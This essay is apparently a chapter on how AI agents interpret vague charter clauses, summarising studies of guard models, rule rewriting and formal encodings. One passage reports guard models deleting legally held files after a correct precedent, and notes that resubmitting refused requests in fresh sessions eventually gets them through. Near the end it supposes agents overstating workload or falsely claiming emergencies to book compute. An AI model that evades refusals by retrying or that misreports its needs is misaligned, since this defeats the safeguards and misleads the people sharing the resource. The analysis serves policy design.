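Precedents can also mislead an agent. In *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026), Tian, Wang and colleagues tested 13 open-weight models as guards that approve or refuse requests. In one task, a guard works through ten files and must not delete any under an active legal hold, an order to preserve documents. The third file looks restricted, but its hold has been lifted, so deleting it is correct. The seventh is still on hold. In a control version, the third file is ordinary.

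Every model was more likely to delete the seventh file after correctly deleting the third, although for two models the increase was too small to distinguish from chance. The worst affected, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, avoided a violation in 94.5% of control runs but only 47.1% of runs in which it had deleted the third file. Qwen3.8-27B's rate fell from 100% to 98.9%. A reviewer looking for the first wrong decision would find none before the violation.

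The guards seem to have copied their earlier action without checking whether the new case was similar. When Tian and colleagues edited the history to show the guard skipping the third file, it became more likely to skip the seventh. When they wrote each file's status beside it, at least 87% of the effect disappeared. Most of the models they asked described the restricted item as allowed just before releasing it, so they weren't knowingly breaking the rule. An interpreter of the compute clause could make the same mistake, correctly allowing a 30% booking because other agents had given up their shares, then allowing the next 30% booking when nobody had.

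The main remedy was a small amount of extra training. Tian and colleagues had Qwen3.8-27B, one of the least affected models, work through lists that paired a restricted item with a similar one whose restriction had been lifted. They then trained 11 of the other models to imitate its decisions. All 11 avoided violations in at least 99.9% of new runs, and did so without refusing everything. The remedy worked for most of the models, but not all, on two kinds of task left out of the training.

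Founders can't retrain the owners' models, so the other remedies that Tian and colleagues tried may be more useful to them. Asking the same model to check each release in a fresh context removed the effect in six of seven models, but it required an extra call and made the guards refer more items to the user. Telling the guard to check each item's status worked in one experiment but not in another. Rewriting the history so that someone else appeared to have released the earlier item also worked in six of seven models, though it failed on the unfamiliar tasks. The success of this rewriting hints that a separate interpreter's rulings may sway an agent less than its own past decisions. All the models were small enough to run on one graphics processor, so the results may not hold for frontier models.

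Repeated requests made the problem worse. When Tian and colleagues sent a refused request ten times, each time in a new session, the most affected guard released the restricted item at least once in about three quarters of the cases. Even a guard that errs on only 5% of requests is more likely than not to release the item within 14 attempts. A hospital's agent would likewise improve its chances by resubmitting its booking to an interpreter with no memory. The charter could therefore make a refusal stand until the facts change, and have the scheduler reject any booking that repeats a refused one.

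## Rewriting clauses and encoding them in formal rule languages

An interpreter settles what "disproportionate" means after someone has booked the compute. The founders could settle it before any dispute, by rewriting the clause in clearer words or by turning it into a program that the scheduler runs. For some clauses, that effort may never prove useful.

### When it pays to settle the meaning early

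The law professor Louis Kaplow gives the usual economic analysis in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). He calls a law a rule if lawmakers settle its content before people act, and a standard if a judge settles it afterwards. For example, a speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at excessive speed is a standard.

A rule usually takes more work to write than a standard, because someone has to work out the right number. A standard takes more work to use, because everyone who wants to obey it, and every judge who applies it, has to work out its content again. The choice therefore depends heavily on how often the question comes up. If the founders would need 40 hours to agree on a measure for "disproportionate", and each disputed booking takes half an hour longer to resolve without one, writing the rule saves time only after 80 disputes. The group would reach that point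 in less than a year at 100 disputes a year, but in 16 years at five a year.

People can also work out what a rule requires more easily than what a standard requires, so they are more likely to follow the rule. Language models reduce this advantage, because an agent can read a standard and apply it to its own booking in seconds. But if ten agents interpret the standard differently, they still cause problems for one another.

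On this analysis, it makes sense to fix in advance what counts as a disproportionate share of compute, because every large booking raises the question and the relevant facts are always the same few numbers. It also makes sense to leave "emergency", the other vague term in the compute clause, open, since emergencies should be rare and no two will be much alike.

Kaplow separates the choice between a rule and a standard from the question of how detailed a law should be. A rule can have many exceptions, and a judge can apply a standard crudely, although people often call rules crude and standards flexible. So if a flat limit on bookings leaves compute idle, the founders may be able to fix it with a more complicated rule that takes spare capacity into account, without going back to a vague clause.

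A standard can also turn into a rule over time. Kaplow's *General Characteristics of Rules* (1997), an encyclopedia entry, treats precedent as part of the same problem because a binding ruling gives a standard content that later actors can look up. So the founders could wait for the first few disputes and write the rule then, with better information. But the hospital, or whoever else is first, would face uncertainty that later parties would avoid.

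### Rewriting a rule until its readers agree

He and colleagues, whose five judge models disagreed so often about Anthropic's principles, also tried to repair the principles. They treat rewriting as an optimisation problem. For a set of rules C and a conversation s, D(C, s) is the entropy of the verdicts that a group of reasonable interpreters would reach. The best wording is the one with the lowest value of

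max D(C, s) + λΩ(C),

where the maximum is over all conversations. It measures disagreement in the worst case. Ω(C) is a penalty for undesirable wording, such as text that is too long or too far from the original, and λ is the weight of that penalty. In their experiments He and colleagues minimised the average disagreement over a set of hard conversations instead of the maximum. That is easier, but a clause with a low average can still have a few terrible cases.

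One of the two methods uses prompting. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, receives a rule and three conversations on which the interpreters had disagreed, and writes ten revisions of the rule. A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, judges a set of hard conversations under each revision, and the revision with the lowest average entropy becomes the starting point for the next round. The process stops after ten rounds, or earlier if a round lowers the average entropy by less than 0.01.

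The other method trains the small model by reinforcement learning, so that it learns to write revisions that earn a high score:

score = 0.8 × (1 − average entropy) + 0.2 × (1 − edit distance)

Edit distance measures how many characters changed, on a scale from 0 to 1. The weights strongly favour agreement. An unchanged rule with an average entropy of 0.9 on the hard conversations scores 0.28, while a revision that shares no text with the original but makes every interpreter agree scores 0.8.

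The best revisions came from a model trained on five rules at once. To test the revisions, He and colleagues used 5,000 conversations that had played no part in the rewriting.

| Subject of the rule | Original duty | Revised duty | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torture, slavery and cruelty | discourage and oppose | not promote or condone | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Privacy, property and association | respect | not infringe upon | 0.345 | 0.096 |
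| Freedom of thought and religion | respect | contain nothing that violates | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Threats to humanity | minimise | prioritise actions that reduce | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Long-term risks for humanity | minimise | prioritise actions that reduce | 0.337 | 0.016 |

These are large drops. Any split among twelve interpreters gives an entropy of at least 0.41 bits (the value for 11 against 1), so an average of 0.033 means that they were unanimous in at least 92% of conversations.

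But the twelve interpreters were all Qwen2.5-32B, each given a different one of the twelve reading strategies from the earlier experiment. The figures show that one model's verdicts vary less under the rewritten rules when it is told to read differently. They don't show that different models agree, and He and colleagues' own results suggest that the two are only loosely related. Qwen's verdicts on the equality rule hardly varied, so by this measure it was already as clear as the revised rules, yet the five models disagreed about it most. The rules on torture and on freedom of thought, which the researchers picked for rewriting because they divided Qwen's twelve readings, were among those that the five models disagreed about least. A group of agents from several developers would have to repeat the test with all its own models as judges.

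### How the meaning moved

Rewriting also changed what some rules require. The original rule on torture required replies to speak against it, but the revised rule only bans promoting it. A soup recipe breaks the original rule, read literally, but not the revised one. Since hardly any conversation is about torture, judges can easily agree that nearly every reply complies with the revised rule.

Judges can also agree because nearly every reply breaks a rule. This may have happened with the revised rule on threats to humanity, since most replies don't prioritise actions that reduce global risks. Entropy is zero whether the judges all find a violation or all find none, and He and colleagues don't report which verdict the judges gave. A clause that everybody breaks, or that nobody can break, is useless in a charter even if its readers always agree.

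Seven annotators compared each revised rule with the original and scored it 1 if it mostly kept the meaning, −1 if it changed the meaning significantly and 0 if they were unsure. The two revised rules about humanity each averaged 1.00, while the rule on torture averaged 0.43, the lowest of the five. The torture rule still passed because most annotators thought it kept the original meaning.

A refiner trained on the torture rule alone produced a different version, which requires a reply to "explicitly condemn and firmly oppose" torture. All seven annotators accepted it as faithful. The procedure therefore turned one unclear rule into two clear ones that conflict, since a reply that doesn't mention torture, such as a soup recipe, complies with one and violates the other. Choosing between them requires deciding what chatbots should do, and neither the entropy score nor the annotators' approval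 settles that.

The prompting method did much worse, and its revisions failed the annotators' test on four of the five rules. It turned the rule on long-term risks into a requirement that every reply include at least one "safety-promoting song or rhyme". He and his colleagues think the method sometimes tailored a rule to the particular conversations in its prompt. Judges would seldom disagree about whether a reply contains a song, so their agreement would not show that the revision had kept the rule's meaning.

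If the founders ran such a procedure on the compute clause, it might well replace "a disproportionate share" with "more than half". Ten agents would then agree about almost every booking, but none of the founders had asked for that limit. The penalty for edits wouldn't protect the founders from such changes, since changing a limit from 10% to 90% alters only one character. The procedure would be more useful for finding which bookings the agents disagree about and proposing wordings for the founders to choose from.

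### Clearer policies and more specific charters

Borkakoty and colleagues tested clarification on agents that had to act. They reran 80 of their ambiguous return requests with the retailer's original policy, with a definite rule for each ambiguity added to the policy, and with a block of hard constraints put in the agent's own instructions. Adding rules to the policy raised policy adherence by an average of 0.26 points on a 1-to-5 scale across four models.

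That is more than chance variation would explain, since the standard deviation of a model's average across repeated runs was at most 0.11. It is still a modest gain for agents whose averages were between 2.16 and 2.94, and GPT-OSS-120B's adherence didn't improve. The score is a judge model's opinion of whether the policy's text supports what an agent says and decides, so an agent with a definite rule to quote should score better even if its decisions are no closer to other agents'. Borkakoty and colleagues don't report whether the four models chose the same outcome more often once the policy was clear, which the founders of a charter would most want to know.

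On average, the hard constraints did worse than the clarified policy on every dimension. The researchers attribute this to fixed directives forcing outcomes that contradict the agent's own reasoning. If that holds for charters, founders should put clarifications in the charter's text, where an agent can reason from them, rather than ask owners to add orders to their agents' prompts.

The only experiment in which several agents share a charter points to the same conclusion, though it tests something else. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* had six agents gather materials in a small grid world, where an overseer periodically eliminated the one that had contributed least. A program then revised their constitution over 30 rounds, keeping what worked. The final version had seven rules in strict order of priority, beginning with one that told agents to deposit needed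 resources immediately. It scored an average of 0.556 out of a possible 0.6 for output, survival and lack of conflict, while a constitution that told agents to be helpful, harmless and honest scored 0.249. Its scores also varied less between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.008 against 0.05.

The paper credits specificity, because "be helpful" leaves an agent to decide whether to gather, share or send messages, and agents under that constitution spent 62% of their actions on communication. But the seven rules also contain better advice. Telling agents to deposit immediately helps in a game that rewards deposits, even if the instruction is no clearer than the alternative. A constitution that told agents to sabotage opponents and hoard resources was fairly specific too, and it scored zero. All six agents ran on GPT-OSS-120B, so the experiment can't show whether specific rules make different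 models act more alike. It does suggest that ranking rules is worthwhile, because an agent that has both wood to deposit and news to report then knows which to do first.

### The logic of rules and exceptions

Ten readers must still interpret a clause rewritten in clearer English. A formal rule language has exact syntax and semantics, so a machine can execute a rule written in it, and everyone who runs the program on the same facts gets the same answer.

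Legal coders often use defeasible deontic logic. "Deontic" means that the logic deals with whether an act is obligatory, permitted or forbidden, and whether a person is exempt from doing it. An act is forbidden when not doing it is obligatory, and a person is exempt from an act when they are permitted not to do it. "Defeasible" means that a rule's conclusion holds unless a stronger rule defeats it, which is how most legal rules with exceptions work.

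Each rule has the form "if these conditions hold, then this follows". Some rules define terms, and others impose duties or grant permissions. When two applicable rules reach opposite conclusions, neither conclusion follows unless someone has declared one rule stronger. A coder can therefore write an exception as a separate rule with the opposite conclusion and a higher priority, without changing the main rule. The logic also allows a fallback duty, such as handing back the excess compute, that applies when someone breaks the main one.

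Cristani, Governatori and colleagues (2025) observe in *Explainability by design* that encoding a legal text as rules implicitly involves explaining it. To encode a clause, a coder must be able to say what it means.

### Encoding the compute clause

The invented clause reads "No agent may take a disproportionate share of the common compute budget, except in an emergency." One way to encode it is the following, where x stands for any agent and the arrow means "normally implies":

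```
share(x) = booked(x) / budget

d1:  share(x) > 1/10      =>  disproportionate(x)
r1:  disproportionate(x)  =>  FORBIDDEN book(x)
r2:  emergency(x)         =>  PERMITTED book(x)

r2 is stronger than r1
```

The first line expresses "share" as a fraction. The coder has to decide whether "take" means "book" or "use", and chooses "book". The budget also needs a time period, because 30% of tonight's processor time may be 1% of the month's.

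Line d1 defines "disproportionate" by head count. The coder could instead have compared the share with the agent's part of the total work without changing the rest of the program. Line r1 is the prohibition, and r2 is the exception. Without the last line, two conflicting rules of equal strength would apply to an agent with an emergency and a large booking, and the program would give no answer.

The hospital's agent books 30%, which is more than a tenth, so d1 makes the share disproportionate and r1 forbids the booking. If someone has established that the hospital has an emergency, r2 also applies and defeats r1. Otherwise, r2 does not apply and the booking is a breach.

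The program uses "emergency" as an undefined predicate, a statement whose truth value must come from outside the program. The hospital's agent would enter "true" and the freight company's agent "false", and the program would give them opposite results. Encoding the clause settles the arithmetic but not the original argument over an overdue schedule.

The coder also has to make choices that are easy to miss in the English sentence. The sentence leaves open whose emergency counts. In the program, emergency(x) applies only to the agent that has the emergency. If the coder had written "emergency" without the x, a crisis at the hospital would let the freight company take a disproportionate share too. The sentence also sets no limit on how much an agent can take in an emergency, so the program allows a booking of 95% as well as one of 30%.

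Even the burden of proof depends on how the coder writes the exception. Suppose another coder drops r2 and puts the exception inside the prohibition, so that a booking is forbidden if it is disproportionate and there is no emergency. In this logic, the prohibition applies only when someone has established that there is no emergency. If nobody can tell whether there is one, the first program stops the hospital's booking and the second allows it, though both coders could sincerely say that they had copied the words "except in an emergency".

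The founders could add a further exception for idle capacity:

```
r3:  booked(x) + wanted_by_others(x) <= budget  =>  PERMITTED book(x)

r3 is stronger than r1
```

If the other nine agents want half the budget, the hospital's 30% fits and r3 permits it. If they want 80%, it doesn't fit, and r1 stands. This probably follows the clause's purpose, but the clause's wording contains no such condition. A textualist would call r3 an amendment, and a programmer working alone might add it without noticing that it goes beyond the text.

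"Emergency" could also be defined to mean that a delay would probably injure someone within 24 hours and that nothing else could prevent the injury. Applying this definition requires deciding what counts as an injury, how probable it is and whether a paper rota would do. These questions are narrower, but they still need judgement. Alternatively, the founders could define an emergency as whatever a named officer at the owner's organisation has signed for. A program can check a signature exactly, but this definition lets the hospital decide its own case unless the officer works for someone else.

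### Different coders, different programs

Sensible people encode even simple laws differently. Greg Conti, Woodrow Hartzog, Lisa Shay and John Nelson gave 52 programmers the speed readings from a car on an hour-long commute and asked each to write a program that issued tickets for speeding. The programs issued anything from no tickets to one for every reading above the limit. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) covered Conti and Hartzog's presentation of the experiment at Stanford.

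A speed limit is about as exact as a law can be, but the programmers got different results from the same data because nobody had defined a single offence. The researchers' own account, *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), explains that programmers could count each reading above the limit as a separate offence or an unbroken stretch of speeding as one, and could treat a longer stretch as more serious or not. Drafters had little reason to consider the question until machines could track a car continuously, which an officer with a speed gun can't do. One group of programmers worked from a specification that lawyers had reviewed, and their results varied less but still differed.

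The same would happen with the compute clause. If the scheduler logs usage every minute, an unlawful booking that runs for six hours could count as one breach or 360. The difference matters mainly if the charter suspends agents after their third breach.

When the law is more complicated, people's programs can have almost nothing in common. In late 2020, three legally trained research assistants in Australia, working alone, each encoded four exceptions in the country's Copyright Act for uses such as research, criticism and parody. They used a programming language based on defeasible deontic logic, and their programs were on average 4.27% similar. A week later they met for two hours to agree on the basic terms, then separately encoded three other sections of the Act, and the average similarity rose to 57.64%.

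That remedy takes little effort and has a big effect, and founders could copy it by publishing a single list of predicates for everyone who encodes the charter. The list would resemble the certified vocabulary that agents might agree on among themselves. But the figures overstate both the problem and the remedy's effect. Two coders who give one idea different names probably look dissimilar even if their programs would always give the same verdict. The assistants also encoded different sections in the two weeks, so part of the rise may come from the text. After the meeting, they still interpreted the text in conflicting ways, and they faced some difficulties, such as uncertain facts, that no coder could have resolved in advance.

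If every agent consults one official program, differences between coders no longer show, because one coder's choices apply to every case. Australia's robodebt system, for example, matched data automatically to find people who had received too much welfare. Its designers had built legal errors into it, and the government demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people who didn't owe it. The class action ended in a settlement worth more than 1.8 billion Australian dollars. A shared program repeats the same mistake until somebody checks it against the text, whereas agents that interpret a clause separately will make different mistakes, and some of them may notice the others'.

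### Models as translators

Translating rules by hand is slow, so researchers have turned to language models to convert ordinary language into formal statements that a machine can check, a task they call autoformalization. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) explains that few people adopted formal methods because they required so much manual specification, and that recent models have made it practical to automate the work.

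Translation can be very accurate when each sentence has one right answer. *Safe Autoformalization* (2026) cites a 2023 system that turned English into temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens when, with more than 95% accuracy. The compute clause has no single right answer. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) notes that an ambiguous sentence doesn't always correspond to a single formal concept. It adds that even with clearer sentences, models may misuse the formal language, add claims that aren't in the sentence, fit only the common cases or leave out part of the sentence. If a model dropped "except in an emergency", the program would run without errors and be wrong only in emergencies.

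*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) translates an airline's policy into Datalog, a simple language of facts and rules, and checks the result in several ways. The pipeline splits the policy into numbered requirements and confirms that each relevant one has a rule, which would catch a missing exception. A model then describes the Datalog rule in English without access to the original sentence. The translation has failed if this description doesn't match the requirement.

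Checks like these work less well on vague words. A model will describe r2 in the compute program as letting an agent book in an emergency, which matches the charter exactly even though nobody has defined an emergency. It will describe d1 and r1 together as barring any agent from booking more than a tenth. The comparison step would then require deciding whether that limit matches "a disproportionate share", which the founders disagreed about.

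The pipeline's last check compares the program's decisions with those of a language-model judge that has read the policy and the conversation. The paper describes this as a measure of consistency with the model's interpretation. High agreement would be good news for an owner who trusts that model. In a group of agents from different developers, it would mean that a program that looks neutral was applying one developer's interpretation to everyone.

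The choice of translating model matters for other reasons too. *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization* (2026) argues that the most capable models are slow, costly and closed, so users can't adapt them. It describes training a smaller open-source model to imitate a frontier model's translations. With an open model, a charter's founders could keep one fixed copy, so no developer could change the charter's meaning with an update. But a model trained this way would still pick up the frontier model's interpretations along with its skill.

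A solver, a program for automated reasoning, can check that paper's translations. This is one clear benefit of formal rules, even with "emergency" undefined. If the charter also required agents to finish accepted work on time, a solver could find the conflict with the compute clause, and the founders could rank the two clauses before any agent had to break one.

This work mostly tests whether a translation is faithful to one text. For a shared charter, it would be more informative to have each owner's model encode the clauses separately, run the ten programs on the same thousand bookings and see where their answers differ. The programs people wrote for a speed limit suggest that the ten programs would probably not be equivalent.

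### Code for the exact part, an interpreter for the rest

A group can encode more than one reading of an ambiguous clause. *Safe Autoformalization* makes several candidate translations of an ambiguous statement, arranges them in a graph by which ones imply which others, and searches the graph for stronger and weaker versions that bracket the intended reading. A scheduler could similarly run every reading that the founders consider defensible, act on its own when all the readings give the same result, and refer the booking to the interpreter when they don't.

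The table applies the head-count and need readings to four bookings. It assumes that nobody has an emergency and that the other agents want all the remaining compute.

| Booking | Agent's part of the total work | Head count | Need | Scheduler's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 9% | allowed | allowed | confirm |
| 9% | none | allowed | breach | refer |
| 30% (the hospital) | 30% | breach | allowed | refer |
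| 95% | 20% | breach | breach | refuse |

This preserves the founders' compromise over "disproportionate" while settling the easy cases. It works as long as somebody can measure need, but an agent that benefits from looking busy has a reason to overstate its workload, which would not affect a head count.

Older software handled exact rules well. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, describe the expert systems of the 1980s, which applied explicit if-then rules that their developers could inspect step by step. These systems were brittle, and when a question fell outside their rules they failed or answered "I don't know". That answer is useful to a scheduler that can refer cases to an interpreter. Bădică and colleagues also point out that agents talking to one another in ordinary language risk the misunderstandings that formal languages were meant to prevent.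 So it would help if agents sent the scheduler numbers and predicates, and used prose only for what the interpreter has to judge.

*From Policy to Logic for Efficient and Interpretable Coverage Assessment* (2026) similarly tries to combine the two. It runs coverage policies through a system of executable rules without trying to translate the whole text into formal logic. The legislative drafter Matthew Waddington is more cautious. According to COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computing, he thinks encoding should mark up the logic of legislation so that people can trace it back to the text, without adding assumptions about procedure. He також thinks it may not be about automating decisions. On this view, the compute program should contain r1, r2 and their priority, which the clause states, while d1 and r3 belong in a separate layer that names whoever chose them. This seems good practice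 even for founders who want automation, because an interpreter can then see which lines it may overrule.

Dividing the work doesn't guarantee that either part works well. The simple program in Im's customer-service test caught forbidden changes only after the fact. Im also tried safeguards that stepped in before an agent changed the database, by checking the evidence, asking the agent to fix a rejected change or handing the conversation to a human. Forbidden changes occurred in 11.1% of conversations without safeguards, and adding them didn't significantly reduce that rate. In the conversations that Im traced, the safeguards rejected valid requests because the summary of evidence they received left out the order's status and the customer's authentication. An interpreter ruling on the hospital's emergency would likewise need facts about wards and rotas, which the scheduler's record of who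 booked what doesn't contain.

Exact limits also change how agents behave. Once the scheduler refuses every other large booking, agents can only get one by claiming an emergency, and owners will presumably tell them to try it. The founders can reduce what an agent gains from such a claim without defining the vague word "emergency". The program could end an emergency booking after 24 hours, cap it at half the budget and deduct it from the agent's share for the following week. The interpreter would still have to decide whether an overdue schedule is an emergency, but if it decided wrongly, the other nine agents would lose at most one night's compute.
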